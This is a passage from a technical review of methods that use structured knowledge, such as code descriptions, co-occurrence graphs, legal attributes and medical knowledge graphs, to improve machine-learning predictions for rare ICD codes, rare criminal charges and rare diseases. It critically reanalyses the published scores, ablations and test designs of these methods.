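Their model, ProBias, combines these descriptions with the co-occurrence probabilities described earlier, which measure how often a common code appears on a rare code's notes. The text encoder GatorTron turns each description into the code's starting vector. Information then flows in one direction, from common codes to rare ones. Rare code $i$ gives common code $j$ the weight

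$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{\text{bin}(i,j)}\right)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned transformations of the two codes' vectors and $d$ is their length. The first term measures how well the two codes match. For the second, ProBias sorts the co-occurrence probabilities into about ten bins and learns one number $b$ for each bin, so it can learn how much more a constant companion should count than an occasional one. Common codes that never appear with the rare code get zero weight.

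The model adds the weighted average of the common codes' vectors to the rare code's vector, then uses the result to search the note. The vector for urea cycle disorder, for example, gains information from the vector for acidosis. This may help the model identify relevant laboratory findings, but it could also raise the rare code's score for the many patients who have acidosis for other reasons.

The table compares ProBias with MSAM, which uses synonyms and is the best earlier model in the comparison. The last two columns show the macro-F1 divided by the share of codes that appear in the test set. If the published score counted all other codes as zero, this gives the average F1 over the tested codes.

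| Dataset | Codes in test set | MSAM | ProBias | MSAM, tested codes | ProBias, tested codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, ICD-9 | 4,075 of 8,921 | 11.4 | 14.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-9 | 6,264 of 11,331 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 28.8 | 33.6 |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 | 9,159 of 26,096 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 18.0 | 21.9 |

The correction multiplies both models' scores by the same factor, so ProBias keeps its relative lead of 17–25%. On the two MIMIC-IV datasets, the models' micro-F1 was nearly the same (63.2% for both on ICD-9, and 58.5% against 58.7% on ICD-10), which is consistent with a gain on rare codes. But the paper gives no results by frequency band, so codes with 50 or 100 notes may account for much of the gain.

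The ablations, which remove parts of the model to see what each contributes, cover only MIMIC-III. With a simple graph in which all co-occurring codes exchange information, macro-F1 was 11.8%. It rose to 12.4% with one-way flow, 13.3% with the probabilities added, and 14.2% with GPT-4o's descriptions in place of code names. No version leaves out the graph entirely, so the experiment doesn't measure how much co-occurrence itself contributes.

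Some of these steps are also no larger than the effect of changing the number of bins, an arbitrary setting. The score was 13.7% with 5 bins, 14.2% with 10 and 13.8% with 15. The ten-bin score matches the final test score, which suggests that the team chose the setting on the test set. The team then used the same setting on both MIMIC-IV datasets, and its method still led. Most of the rival scores come from other papers, so the replication's warning about unequal tuning applies here too.

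### CoLa-ICD

Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence about rare codes because they report results for their model, CoLa-ICD, by frequency band. A graph neural network mixes the vectors of each code's terms (its description, thesaurus synonyms and phrases from Gemini) with those of ten codes that occur with it unusually often. The model uses each term separately to search the note, then combines the results into a probability for the code.

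The model is also trained with contrastive learning, which moves the evidence found in the note closer to the vector of the right code and further from those of 128 wrong codes. About 30% of the wrong codes are the ones most similar to the evidence, so the model learns to tell similar codes apart. In one example, it linked "actual drinking of bleach" to the rare code for the toxic effect of a caustic substance, while GKI-ICD, the strongest competing model, missed that code.

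The table gives micro-F1 in percent on MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 notes. PLM-CA is a revised PLM-ICD with no added knowledge. GKI-ICD adds synonyms and hierarchy to each code's text description.

| Training notes per code | Codes | PLM-CA | MSMN | GKI-ICD | CoLa-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 | 480 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
| 101–500 | 1,067 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 46.6 | 49.8 |
| 51–100 | 960 | 27.3 | 35.4 | 39.8 | 42.6 |
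| 11–50 | 3,906 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| 1–10 | 19,532 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 |

CoLa-ICD's lead over GKI-ICD grows from about 3 points on common codes to nearly 8 on the rarest. The score for each frequency band pools all decisions in that band, so the error in the old macro-F1 doesn't affect it. The gain on rare codes is also large in relative terms, and CoLa-ICD does better on codes with at most ten notes than PLM-CA does on codes with 11 to 50.

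The result is still poor in absolute terms. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 20.4% would mean that the model misses about four in five uses of these codes and that about four in five of the rare codes it assigns are wrong.

The comparison with PLM-CA probably also exaggerates the value of added knowledge. On MIMIC-IV's ICD-9 notes, Cheng and colleagues report macro-F1 scores of 33.7% for CoLa-ICD, 29.8% for GKI-ICD and 18.4% for PLM-CA, which appear to be corrected scores. In the replication, plain PLM-ICD matched GKI-ICD's 29.8% on such notes. The two studies may have used different sets of codes, which could explain the gap in macro-F1 between PLM-CA and PLM-ICD but would hardly explain why PLM-CA's micro-F1 was also almost 4 points lower. Against a well-tuned baseline, CoLa-ICD's lead in macro-F1 on this dataset might be about 4 points instead of 15.

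In ablations of CoLa-ICD, micro-F1 on the rarest ICD-10 codes fell from 20.4% to 18.1% without the co-occurrence graph, to 17.3% without contrastive learning, and to 15.5% with only the official descriptions. Adding thesaurus synonyms to the descriptions raised the score to 17.1%, and adding Gemini's phrases instead raised it to 17.3%. Contrastive learning, which adds no outside facts, helped more than the graph. Even with only the official descriptions, the model had some synonym knowledge, because it reads notes with SapBERT, an encoder pretrained to match synonyms from the same thesaurus.

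The way the model chooses a code's ten neighbours may explain why the graph adds so little. It scores each pair of codes by

$$\text{PPMI}(i,j) = \max\!\left(\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},\; 0\right)$$

which corrects for the fact that common codes turn up everywhere. But for a code with a single training note, every other code on that note has $P(i,j) = P(i)$, and the score becomes $\log(1/P(j))$. The rarest companions then get the highest scores. A note with 16 codes offers 15 possible neighbours, and the model keeps the ten rarest, whose own vectors also rest on little data. ProBias avoids this by letting only common codes send information.

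### Graphs of a single patient

*Structured Information Matters* (2025) builds a graph from each patient's note instead of from the codes. Software extracts entities such as problems, tests, treatments and drugs, an average of 183 per note, and links related ones, such as the drug lisinopril and its strength, 40 mg. A graph neural network turns the entities into vectors, and for each code the model searches both the note's words and the graph.

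Adding these graphs to PLM-ICD raised macro-F1 on MIMIC-III from 9.7% to 11.1%. On a smaller dataset with only the 50 most common codes, it rose by 3.2 points, and the paper concludes that common codes benefit more. But the 1.4-point gain on MIMIC-III becomes about 3.0 points when macro-F1 is averaged only over tested codes, so the two gains are almost equal. This suggests that the graph helps the model read notes in general. It adds little about what a rare code means, since nearly everything in it was already in the note.

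Removing the "problem" entities lowered macro-F1 to 9.8%, close to PLM-ICD's score. Removing any one type of link lowered macro-F1 by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The study didn't include a plain list of the same entities as a comparison, so the benefit could come largely from highlighting the diagnoses in a long text.

### Gains without added structure

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues compare their models with one that reweights rare codes during training. This is a serious gap because CoLa-ICD uses one threshold for all codes, chosen to maximise overall micro-F1, and such a threshold suits common codes. Some of PLM-CA's failure on the rarest codes may therefore come from a prior skewed towards common codes, which reweighting or a lower threshold could partly correct without adding any knowledge.

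At the standard threshold, the model in the Danish study found 21.3% of the 389 test cases that staff had coded as suicidal behaviour or self-harm. It relied on the right words in the notes but gave these cases low scores, probably because staff had left the code out of many training cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raised the share to 64.5%. The model also flagged 917 cases without the code, and a manual check of 50 of them found that 86% should have had it. These codes aren't rare by the ten-case standard, but the result shows that some apparent errors are due to missing codes.

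Increasing the training set from 50,000 to 1.8 million patients also raised macro-F1 on disease categories from 25.6% to 47.3% and micro-F1 from 59.9% to 71.8%. Even then, the model never predicted 20.1% of the codes, most of them rare. Few hospitals could collect this many records, and codes that are rare in a population of millions would still have few examples.

Synthetic notes, such as those of Vo and colleagues, are a cheaper way to get more examples. In *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, generated notes improved results on the codes they targeted and on related codes, but slightly lowered overall performance. Both sets of notes relied on the code hierarchy, so neither study tests the effect of extra data alone.

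### Agents that read the coding manual

Language-model agents can look codes up, so they don't need training notes. *Exploring LLM Multi-Agents for ICD Coding* (2024) tested several cooperating agents on a set of rare MIMIC-III codes. Their micro-F1 was 37.6% with GPT-4, compared with 17.3% for MSMN. With GPT-4o it was only 29.7%, so the result depended heavily on the model.

Motzfeldt and colleagues built a system that follows the steps of a human coder. One agent marks passages in the note that might justify a code. For each passage, a search finds the ten closest terms in the alphabetical index, and a second agent picks the ones that fit. A third agent checks the resulting codes against the guidelines for their chapter, and a fourth resolves conflicts and puts the codes in order. The system looks up structured knowledge when coding a note instead of building it into a trained model.

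The researchers tested it on MDACE, a set of 354 patient charts in which experts marked the evidence for each code. The table gives F1 in percent.

| System | Codes to choose from | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | about 1,000 | 48 | 25 |
| PLM-ICD | about 6,000 | 46 | 21 |
| Agents, 235-billion-parameter model | about 1,000 | 43 | 28 |
| Agents, 70-billion-parameter model | about 1,000 | 38 | 24 |
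| Agents, 70-billion-parameter model | about 70,000 | 32 | 14 |

Motzfeldt and colleagues conclude that the agents are better on rare codes. Their evidence is a 3-point lead in macro-F1 on a test set where most codes can have only a few cases, and they do not break the results down by code frequency. The 1,000 candidates were the codes that occur in MDACE, which is information no hospital would have. When the smaller version had to choose from the full catalogue, its macro-F1 fell to 14%. PLM-ICD, however, had the advantage of training on notes from the same hospital.

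Another test suggests that the manual itself helps. The checking agent did better when it saw short descriptions of the codes instead of only their numbers, and better still with the chapter guidelines, especially when there were many candidates. Finding the right index entry was harder. For cancers, injuries and external causes, the search often failed even when the researchers gave it the passages that experts had marked. Injuries are also difficult because the guidelines require several codes that fit together, so *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* set aside 153 notes with injury and external-cause codes as a separate test.

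### Codes with no examples

Co-occurrence data can't help with a code that has no training notes. In ProBias, such a code has no links to common codes, so the model has only the vector from its GPT-4o description. CoLa-ICD has the same limit because it also counts co-occurrences in the training notes. Its frequency bands start at one note, so the results don't cover unseen codes.

The other forms of structure don't have this problem, since a code's description, synonyms and place in the hierarchy exist before any patient is given the code. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* computes each code's representation from its description, so the system can consider codes that never occurred in training. An agent can likewise find any code in the index, including rare ones such as W59.22, "Struck by a turtle". No public dataset covers all of ICD-10, so it is unknown how well these methods work across the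 whole catalogue.

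## Comparative experiments in predicting criminal charges

Charge prediction has far fewer case types than medical coding, and a statute defines each one. Many charges differ from a similar charge in a single legal point. The task can therefore help test whether structured knowledge helps with a type mainly because it is easily confused with another, rather than because it is rare, which the coding experiments leave open.

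Chinese courts publish their judgments, and researchers extract the facts, the law article applied, the charge and the prison term. A model reads the facts and predicts the rest. The full CAIL2018 collection is highly skewed, but many studies use trimmed versions of it. *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in keeping only articles and charges with at least 100 cases. Its smaller version has 101,619 training cases and 119 charges, and its larger one has about 1.6 million cases and 130 charges. Neither contains a rare type in the sense used here. The court that chose the charge also wrote up the facts, so the wording may already lean towards that charge.

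Nearly all Chinese criminal judges follow the Four Elements Theory, as *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* explains. Under this theory, a crime needs a subject (whoever commits it), an object (the person, property or interest it harms), a conduct (the harmful act) and a mental state (intent or negligence). Two charges can share three of the four. The articles on bribery are an example:

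| | State employee | Company employee |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a bribe | Article 385 | Article 163 |
| Giving a bribe to one | Article 389 | Article 164 |

Case reports for different bribery charges can look almost the same, so a model has to identify whom the bribed person worked for and whether the defendant gave or took the bribe.

### Ten legal attributes

To choose their ten attributes, Hu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and listed the pairs of charges it confused. The law students then defined attributes that separate these pairs, such as physical injury, which separates intentional injury from affray.

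The full model weighs the words of the facts separately for each of ten attributes and predicts yes or no for each. It averages the ten resulting summaries and combines the average with a general summary of the case to choose the charge. The table compares the macro-F1 scores, in percent, of this model and an LSTM of similar size trained on the same 61,589 cases.

| Cases per charge | Charges | LSTM | With attributes | Gain |
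|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 49 | 32.6 | 49.7 | 17.1 |
| 11–100 | 51 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Over 100 | 49 | 83.3 | 85.2 | 1.9 |

The gain is nine times as large on the rarest charges as on the most common ones, as expected if structured knowledge makes up for missing cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed (93.4% against 92.7%). The size of the gain on the rarest charges is uncertain because the test set is an eighth of the size of the training set. A charge with ten cases has about one test case, and a 17-point gain on 49 charges amounts to about eight charges.

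Hu and colleagues also tested a version that learned to predict the attributes but did not use the attribute summaries when choosing the charge. Its macro-F1 over all charges was 57.2%, against 57.3% for a plain LSTM and 64.9% for the full model. Using the attributes only as a training signal therefore didn't help, and the gain came from using the ten summaries to choose the charge. No version kept the ten summaries while removing the attribute labels or swapping them between charges, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the law students' table and how much from the added model components.

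The attributes did little to help predict prison terms. Xu and colleagues tested the method on their versions of CAIL2018, with the terms sorted into 11 ranges. Its macro-F1 for terms was 27.1% on the smaller version, against 31.4% for a plain recurrent network (a family that includes the LSTM), and 43.4% against 42.0% on the larger one. They explain that the attributes only identify charges. All cases with the same charge have the same attributes, so the theft of a phone and the theft of a car are labeled identically, although a court would sentence them differently.

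In predicting the charges themselves, the attribute method scored 81.6% on the smaller version, against 82.1% for the plain network, but was 2 points ahead on the larger one. Every charge in these versions has at least 100 cases, so a small gain is to be expected from the results by frequency.

### A graph of easily confused law articles

Xu and colleagues argue that expert attributes are hard to carry over to other legal systems. Their model, D-LADAN, takes its structure from the text of the law instead. It compares the vocabulary of every pair of articles and links the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. Linked articles form a community, such as the two articles on taking bribes. The model then subtracts from each article what it shares with its neighbours:

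$$v_i' = \Phi v_i - \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} \Psi\,(v_i \oplus v_j) + b$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for article $i$, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end, and $\Phi$, $\Psi$ and $b$ are learned. For the two articles on taking bribes, what remains should mostly concern the employer. The model estimates which community a case belongs to, then reads the facts again, giving more weight to words that help distinguish the articles in that community.

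The second part of D-LADAN deals with the skew in the data. If the data contain many cases of taking bribes and few of giving them, the network can start to treat the two alike, even though the statutes clearly separate them. Fang and colleagues describe a similar crowding of rare types' vectors. D-LADAN keeps a running average of the network's own vectors for the articles, measures which have become similar during training, and applies a weighted form of the same subtraction. This part uses no outside knowledge.

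Removing the parts one at a time shows what each contributes. The table gives macro-F1 on the smaller CAIL2018 version.

| Model | Law articles | Charges | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 74.9 | 82.1 | 31.4 |
| With the graph of articles | 76.5 | 82.7 | 32.7 |
| With the graph and the running average | 79.7 | 85.5 | 36.9 |

The graph accounts for 0.6 of the 3.4 points gained in predicting charges. Most of the improvement comes from correcting the network's own confusions between charges, which requires no legal knowledge.

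The graph seems to help more when charges are very rare. On the 49 rarest charges in Hu and colleagues' data, the model with only the graph scored 51.0% and the full D-LADAN 59.2%, compared with 49.7% for the attribute method and 32.6% for the LSTM. The first two scores equal 25 and 29 out of 49, as if each charge had a single test case, so the difference between the two versions may be only four cases. The LSTM's scores also match those Hu and colleagues published in 2018. Xu and colleagues probably copied them, in which case some of the gap between the LSTM and the graph models may reflect a better-built network.

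Xu and colleagues also scored the models on the rare articles and charges in the smaller version of CAIL2018, defined as those with fewer than 200 cases. D-LADAN's lead over three competing models was larger on these rare types than on all types together. The model version with only the graph did worse on the rare types than two of those competitors.

D-LADAN can use different networks to process the facts, and its gain depends heavily on which one is used. Lawformer is a language model like BERT, but pretrained on Chinese legal documents. The table gives macro-F1 for charge prediction.

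| Dataset | Base model | Alone | Gain from D-LADAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018, smaller version | Recurrent network | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| | BERT | 85.7 | 2.8 |
| | Lawformer | 88.3 | 0.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, about 62,000 cases | Recurrent network | 57.0 | 15.6 |
| | BERT | 74.0 | 2.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, about 307,000 cases | Recurrent network | 67.9 | 11.0 |
| | BERT | 84.2 | 0.6 |

The gain from D-LADAN shrinks with stronger models partly because they leave fewer errors to correct. On the CAIL2018 version, D-LADAN removed about 19% of the remaining error for both the recurrent network and BERT, but only 7% for Lawformer. Xu and colleagues suggest that stronger language models have already learned to make some of these fine distinctions. On all three datasets, BERT alone scored higher than the recurrent network with D-LADAN.

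### Language models that look up the law

*GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) gives a larger language model three ways to consult legal sources while it reasons about a case. The first adds to the charges the model is considering, drawing on similar charges from the same and other chapters of the Criminal Law and on charges that often occur together with them. The second retrieves five past cases, each with an explanation of why its charge applies and similar ones don't. A language model wrote these explanations in advance. The third searches the web for legal rules, such as the thresholds for a charge.

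The test set had 1,000 CAIL2018 cases sampled evenly across 190 charges, about five per charge. Yang and colleagues also report results on "difficult" charges, which include both those with fewer than 100 cases and those that are easily confused, such as robbery and snatching. The table gives accuracy in percent. QwQ-32B is an open reasoning model.

| Method | All charges | Difficult charges |
|---|---|---|
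| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.8 | not reported |
| QwQ-32B alone | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| QwQ-32B with five past cases | 89.4 | 84.6 |
| QwQ-32B with GLARE | 89.7 | 90.7 |

GLARE beats simple retrieval of past cases by 0.3 points on all charges and by 6.1 on the difficult ones. This is encouraging for rare charges, but the difficult group combines rare and easily confused charges, so it is unclear which of them improved.

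Nearly all of GLARE's gain depends on the past cases. Without them, accuracy fell to 80.0%, below that of QwQ-32B alone. It was 89.6% without the added charges and the same without web search. The added charges are the only aid built directly on the structure of the law, and they seem to contribute almost nothing. But they may help indirectly, because the explanations attached to the past cases compare the right charge with similar charges chosen the same way as the added ones.

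Training a model to search well makes a larger difference than giving it sources to search. If a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it, for example, a search for the elements of fraud won't settle the charge, because the line between fraud and theft depends on what the victim intended in handing over the phone. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write better searches of statutes, past cases, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. They trained it first on successful attempts at cases, then with reinforcement learning, in which a larger model also scored each search against criteria drawn from comparing successful and failed attempts at the same case.

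The balanced test sets contain 1,000 CAIL2018 cases and 2,000 cases with several defendants, and together they cover 201 charges. On the CAIL2018 cases, macro-F1 for charges was as follows:

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools, untrained | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with GLARE | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised training only | 68.5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 68.7 |
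| LegalEvolver | 71.9 |

Access to the sources added less than a point. The ablation results are averages over articles, charges and prison terms on both test sets. Removing both training stages lowered the average by 14.3 points. Removing only the reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.0, and keeping the reinforcement learning but dropping the scores for searches lowered it by 1.6. Most of the gain therefore came from the supervised stage. LegalEvolver's accuracy on charges was 1.1 points above the next best method, or 11 cases in 1,000. The paper doesn't break the results down by how common each charge is in the training data, although a balanced test set would make this easy.

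Scores from GLARE and LegalEvolver aren't comparable, even though the two papers' experiments have similar designs. Fine-tuned BERT had a macro-F1 of 83.3% in GLARE's test and 68.7% in LegalEvolver's.

Retrieval can also mislead a model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LegalGraphRAG*, added legally plausible but irrelevant documents to a model's input. Its accuracy on charges fell from 42.8% to 34.9% with two such documents and to 29.8% with six. This problem probably affects rare charges most, because a search for five past cases of a charge that has only two will fill the other places with cases of similar charges. The LegalGraphRAG system stores cases, articles of law and interpretations in a layered graph, and one of its agents checks an article's conditions against the facts before the system relies on that article.

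### Wording or law

*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* tested whether models use the elements that define a charge. The researchers took 200 cases of one charge and edited the facts so that a neighbouring charge applied. For example, adding a weapon turns a forcible seizure into robbery, and adding violence turns a theft into robbery. Each edit had a common form and an unusual one. The table shows the percentage of edited cases in which a model still predicted the original charge, so lower is better.

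| Model | Seizure, knife | Seizure, baton | Theft, switchblade | Theft, pepper spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' attribute model | 91.0 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| BERT | 14.5 | 88.0 | 26.0 | 88.0 |
| Lawformer | 48.0 | 84.0 | 33.5 | 59.5 |

BERT seems to have learned to associate robbery with knives but not with weapons in general. Lawformer made a similar mistake by learning to treat "did not pay back money" as a sign of misappropriating funds, even in a case where the phrase described what happened after the investigation began, when repayment no longer mattered.

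The attribute model did worst of the three on these edits, although its macro-F1 on the study's ordinary test set was 71.7%, against 59.8% for a similar network without attributes. The researchers say the attributes are too coarse. That could explain the result of another test, which moved a traffic accident to a road closed to the public, because none of the ten attributes covers the type of road. But it doesn't explain the theft results, because violence is one of the ten. A more likely cause is that every case is labeled with the attributes of its charge, so the model can learn to predict "no violence" from the general features of a theft report, whether or not anyone was hurt.

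The study also deleted every sentence about one of the four elements, which should leave the defendant innocent. Lawformer kept its original charge in 71% of cases when the conduct was missing and in 92% when the subject was missing. The training data included only about 230 innocent defendants, so "innocent" was an uncommon type. A prior skewed towards conviction may explain part of this result.

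### Rare or easily confused

The effects of rarity and confusability are hard to separate because skew makes types easier to confuse, as the bribery example shows. Separating them would require comparing results on four groups of charges: rare and confusable, rare and distinctive, common and confusable, and common and distinctive. None of these studies reports such a comparison. GLARE's difficult charges mix three of the four groups. Hu and colleagues split their results by frequency, but they designed the attributes to separate confusable pairs, so the gain on rare charges could come from addressing either rarity or confusability.

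Their three datasets have the same 149 charges and the same attributes, so the legal distance between charges is fixed while the number of training cases grows from about 62,000 to 307,000. The attribute model's lead over the best plain LSTM was 7.6 points on the smallest set, 4.4 on the middle one and 5.2 on the largest. D-LADAN's gain over BERT fell from 2.2 to 1.6 and then 0.6. A shortage of cases therefore explains part of the benefit. The remaining gain on the largest set could come from confusable charges or from charges that are still rare there.

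The other results suggest that these kinds of knowledge don't help much just because charges are easy to confuse. When every charge had at least 100 cases, the graph of articles added 0.6 points. Forcible seizure and robbery also differ by one element, and the attribute model missed nearly all the edits that turned one into the other. But the edits test something different from accuracy on real cases, and their charges were not matched with rare ones.

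A rare charge with distinctive facts may need little help from structured knowledge. Few other charges involve a prisoner climbing a wall, so a handful of jailbreak cases could be enough. The benefit should be greatest for a rare charge that resembles a common one. Researchers could test this by cutting robbery to ten training cases while leaving theft alone, training the model with and without the attributes, and then repeating the experiment with a charge that resembles no other. They would also need to scramble the attributes or the graph as a control, as a later study of causal graphs for legal cases did with random edges.

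### Beyond Chinese criminal law

The experiments on attributes, D-LADAN, GLARE and LegalEvolver all use Chinese judgments, so they provide no direct evidence about other countries. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists 31 datasets in six languages, and nearly all of those for predicting criminal charges are Chinese. Datasets from the European Court of Human Rights are used for different tasks, such as predicting whether the facts violate a particular article.

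Methods that rely on statutes should carry over best to other civil-law countries, where judges also start from legislation. The legal content would still have to change, since another country may not treat a seizure as robbery because the offender carried a concealed weapon. Rebuilding the attribute table would be quick, since the original took less than ten hours, and D-LADAN can compute its graph from any criminal code.

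Common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom are a harder case. Their judges look to earlier decisions when a statute is unclear, so a table of statutory elements omits part of the law, and a rare offence has few decisions to supply it. Juries also don't have to give reasons for their verdicts, whereas a Chinese judgment sets out the facts the court found. A comparable training set would therefore have to use other documents, such as indictments or appeal decisions, whose wording could reveal more or less of the answer.

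## Experiments that train models on a knowledge graph

In most of the coding and charge experiments, models learned mainly from labelled cases, with structured knowledge as a supplement. In graph-based supervision, models learn from the knowledge graph itself. This is attractive for rare diseases because a graph can supply examples of a disease that no hospital in the training data has seen.

The results of these experiments can be hard to judge because researchers often build the test from the same graph as the training data. A model can do well on such a test by learning what the graph contains, including its mistakes, without getting better at diagnosing patients.

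### Graph neural networks

TxGNN, which Huang, Chandak and colleagues published in 2024, is a graph neural network that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. Its graph covers 17,080 diseases, most of which have no approved drug. The network learns by predicting the graph's links. For a disease with no known treatment, it uses information from diseases with similar neighbours in the graph, such as genes and symptoms. This resembles the shrinkage described earlier, but it selects related diseases by similarity instead of by a hierarchy.

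To test it, the team removed every known treatment for all the diseases in an area, such as mental health, and had the network recover them. They reported 49.2% higher accuracy in predicting treatments than earlier methods. Removing a whole area is stricter than removing one disease, because closely related diseases lose their treatments too. But the test still counted only treatments recorded in the graph as correct, and diseases with recorded treatments tend to be well studied. Brière and colleagues found a more than fivefold gap between held-out diseases and Orphanet's rare-disease pairs, so this can matter a lot.

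SHEPHERD, one of the tools that Cara and colleagues compared with RareNet, ranks the genes that might explain a patient's symptoms. Alsentzer, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it first on a graph of rare diseases and then on about 40,000 simulated patients. They tested it on 465 real patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose illness doctors could not identify. SHEPHERD ranked the right gene first for 40% of them.

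These patients are real, so the result is good evidence that training on simulated patients can carry over to people with very rare diseases. But the tool had a list of candidate genes for each patient, and the 40% depends partly on how short those lists were. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the tool's much lower score on Cara and colleagues' simulated patients.

### Training dialogues from an expert system

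Simulated cases can also come from rules that doctors wrote. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, started from an expert system descended from Internist-1, a 1982 diagnostic program. For each link between a disease and a finding, medical experts had scored from 1 to 5 how often the finding occurs in the disease and how strongly it suggests the disease.

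RareScale picked a disease and simulated a patient by setting each possible finding as present or absent. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turned the list of findings into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. This produced about 43,000 conversations covering 575 rare diseases. A small Llama model learned to name up to five candidate diseases from a conversation. GPT-4o then drafted its own diagnoses and, given the small model's candidates, produced a final list of five.

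| Source of rare-disease candidates | Right disease in the top five | Right disease first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o itself | 52.7% | 26.0% |
| Small model trained on the simulations | 74.4% | 33.1% |

In the middle row, the control, prompting GPT-4o to think of rare diseases made it slightly worse, so the gain came from what the small model had learned.

However, the test conversations came from the same simulator. Schumacher and colleagues kept a simulated case only if the expert system ranked the intended disease first, a filter that real patients don't go through. The expert system would therefore have diagnosed every test case correctly from the full list of findings. They also dropped 55 diseases that rarely passed this filter, such as Friedreich's ataxia, which is hard to identify from symptoms alone.

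The small model also depended heavily on wording. After training only on GPT-4o's conversations, it had the right disease among its candidates for 88.0% of GPT-4o's test conversations but only 44.2% of Claude's. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the weak results on Claude's conversations to having less Claude training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on a reduced set of GPT-4o's conversations scored 70.9% on GPT-4o's test set and 37.2% on Claude's. Both language models worked from the same expert system, so the medical content was similar, and the small model had evidently learned something about how GPT-4o portrays patients. Training on both sets raised the score on Claude's conversations to 77.8%, which suggests that more varied wording would help with real patients too.

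Third-year medical students checked a sample and agreed that the conversation could describe the disease in 90.5% of the genuine cases. They also accepted about a quarter of the deliberately mismatched cases, so the 90.5% figure is weaker support than it looks.

RareScale needed about 40 to 50 conversations per disease to reach its best results. It works by making rare diseases common in the training data, which is possible only where experts have already written a good entry. The test included no patients with common diseases, so it can't show how often the system would suggest a rare disease to someone with flu. This matters because ruling out a rare disease can take expensive tests.

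### Exam questions from graph paths

The next two studies come from one group at Princeton. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) used a graph drawn from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains to connect medical vocabularies. Their program picks a starting entity, favouring those it has used least, and follows one to three links at random. One path runs from diabetes to kidney disease, which diabetes makes more likely, and then to anaemia, which kidney disease can cause.

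Gemini 2.0 Flash turns each path into a multiple-choice question about an imaginary patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can see the path, writes out the reasoning to the answer. Language models then run two more checks and discard questions whose answer or reasoning doesn't follow from the path. The team fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 24,000 such questions.

They built their test, ICD-Bench, the same way. It has 3,675 questions in 15 areas of medicine. Each area has 100 questions with two links, 100 with three, 30 with four and 15 with five. No test question uses the same path as a training question, but individual links can appear in both.

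The fine-tuned model beat the open models by 10–20% on ICD-Bench, and also beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead over those two was larger in less common areas, such as congenital abnormalities, than in cancer or heart disease. This is the study's closest evidence about rare types, but each area of medicine contains both common and rare diseases. The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned model, which could take a majority vote over up to 16 answers, while o3 and Gemini each gave one.

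Results differed on four medical exams that did not come from the graph. The table shows accuracy in percent, with voting used for both models.

| Exam | QwQ-32B | After training on graph questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| PubMedQA | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| MedMCQA | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 91.6 | 92.9 |

The average gain is about 0.4 points. Dedhia and colleagues argue that these exams mostly test recall, while their training teaches models to combine facts. But the gap between the two kinds of test would likely also appear if much of the gain on ICD-Bench came from learning the graph and the style of its questions.

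In one published example, the path through the knowledge graph links pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a rare disease in which tiny stones fill the lungs, to high blood pressure in the lungs and then to nitric oxide as a treatment. The language model wrote a question from this path, but the correct option is sildenafil, a drug that isn't on the path. The medical knowledge in the question therefore did not come only from the graph.

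### A reward for naming the path

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, added reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes two answers to each question, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely. The score adds a reward for the answer to a reward for the reasoning:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{path}}, \qquad R_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

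$$R_{\text{path}} = \phi \cdot \min\left(1.2\,\frac{|T(r)\cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|} + 0.3\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,|T(r)\cap T(P)|\ge 2\,\big],\; 1.5\right)$$

Here $T(P)$ is the set of words in the names of the entities on the path, and $T(r)$ is the set of words in the model's reasoning. The fraction is the share of the path's words that appear in the reasoning. The second term adds 0.3 if at least two of them appear, and $\phi$ lowers the reward if the model repeats itself.

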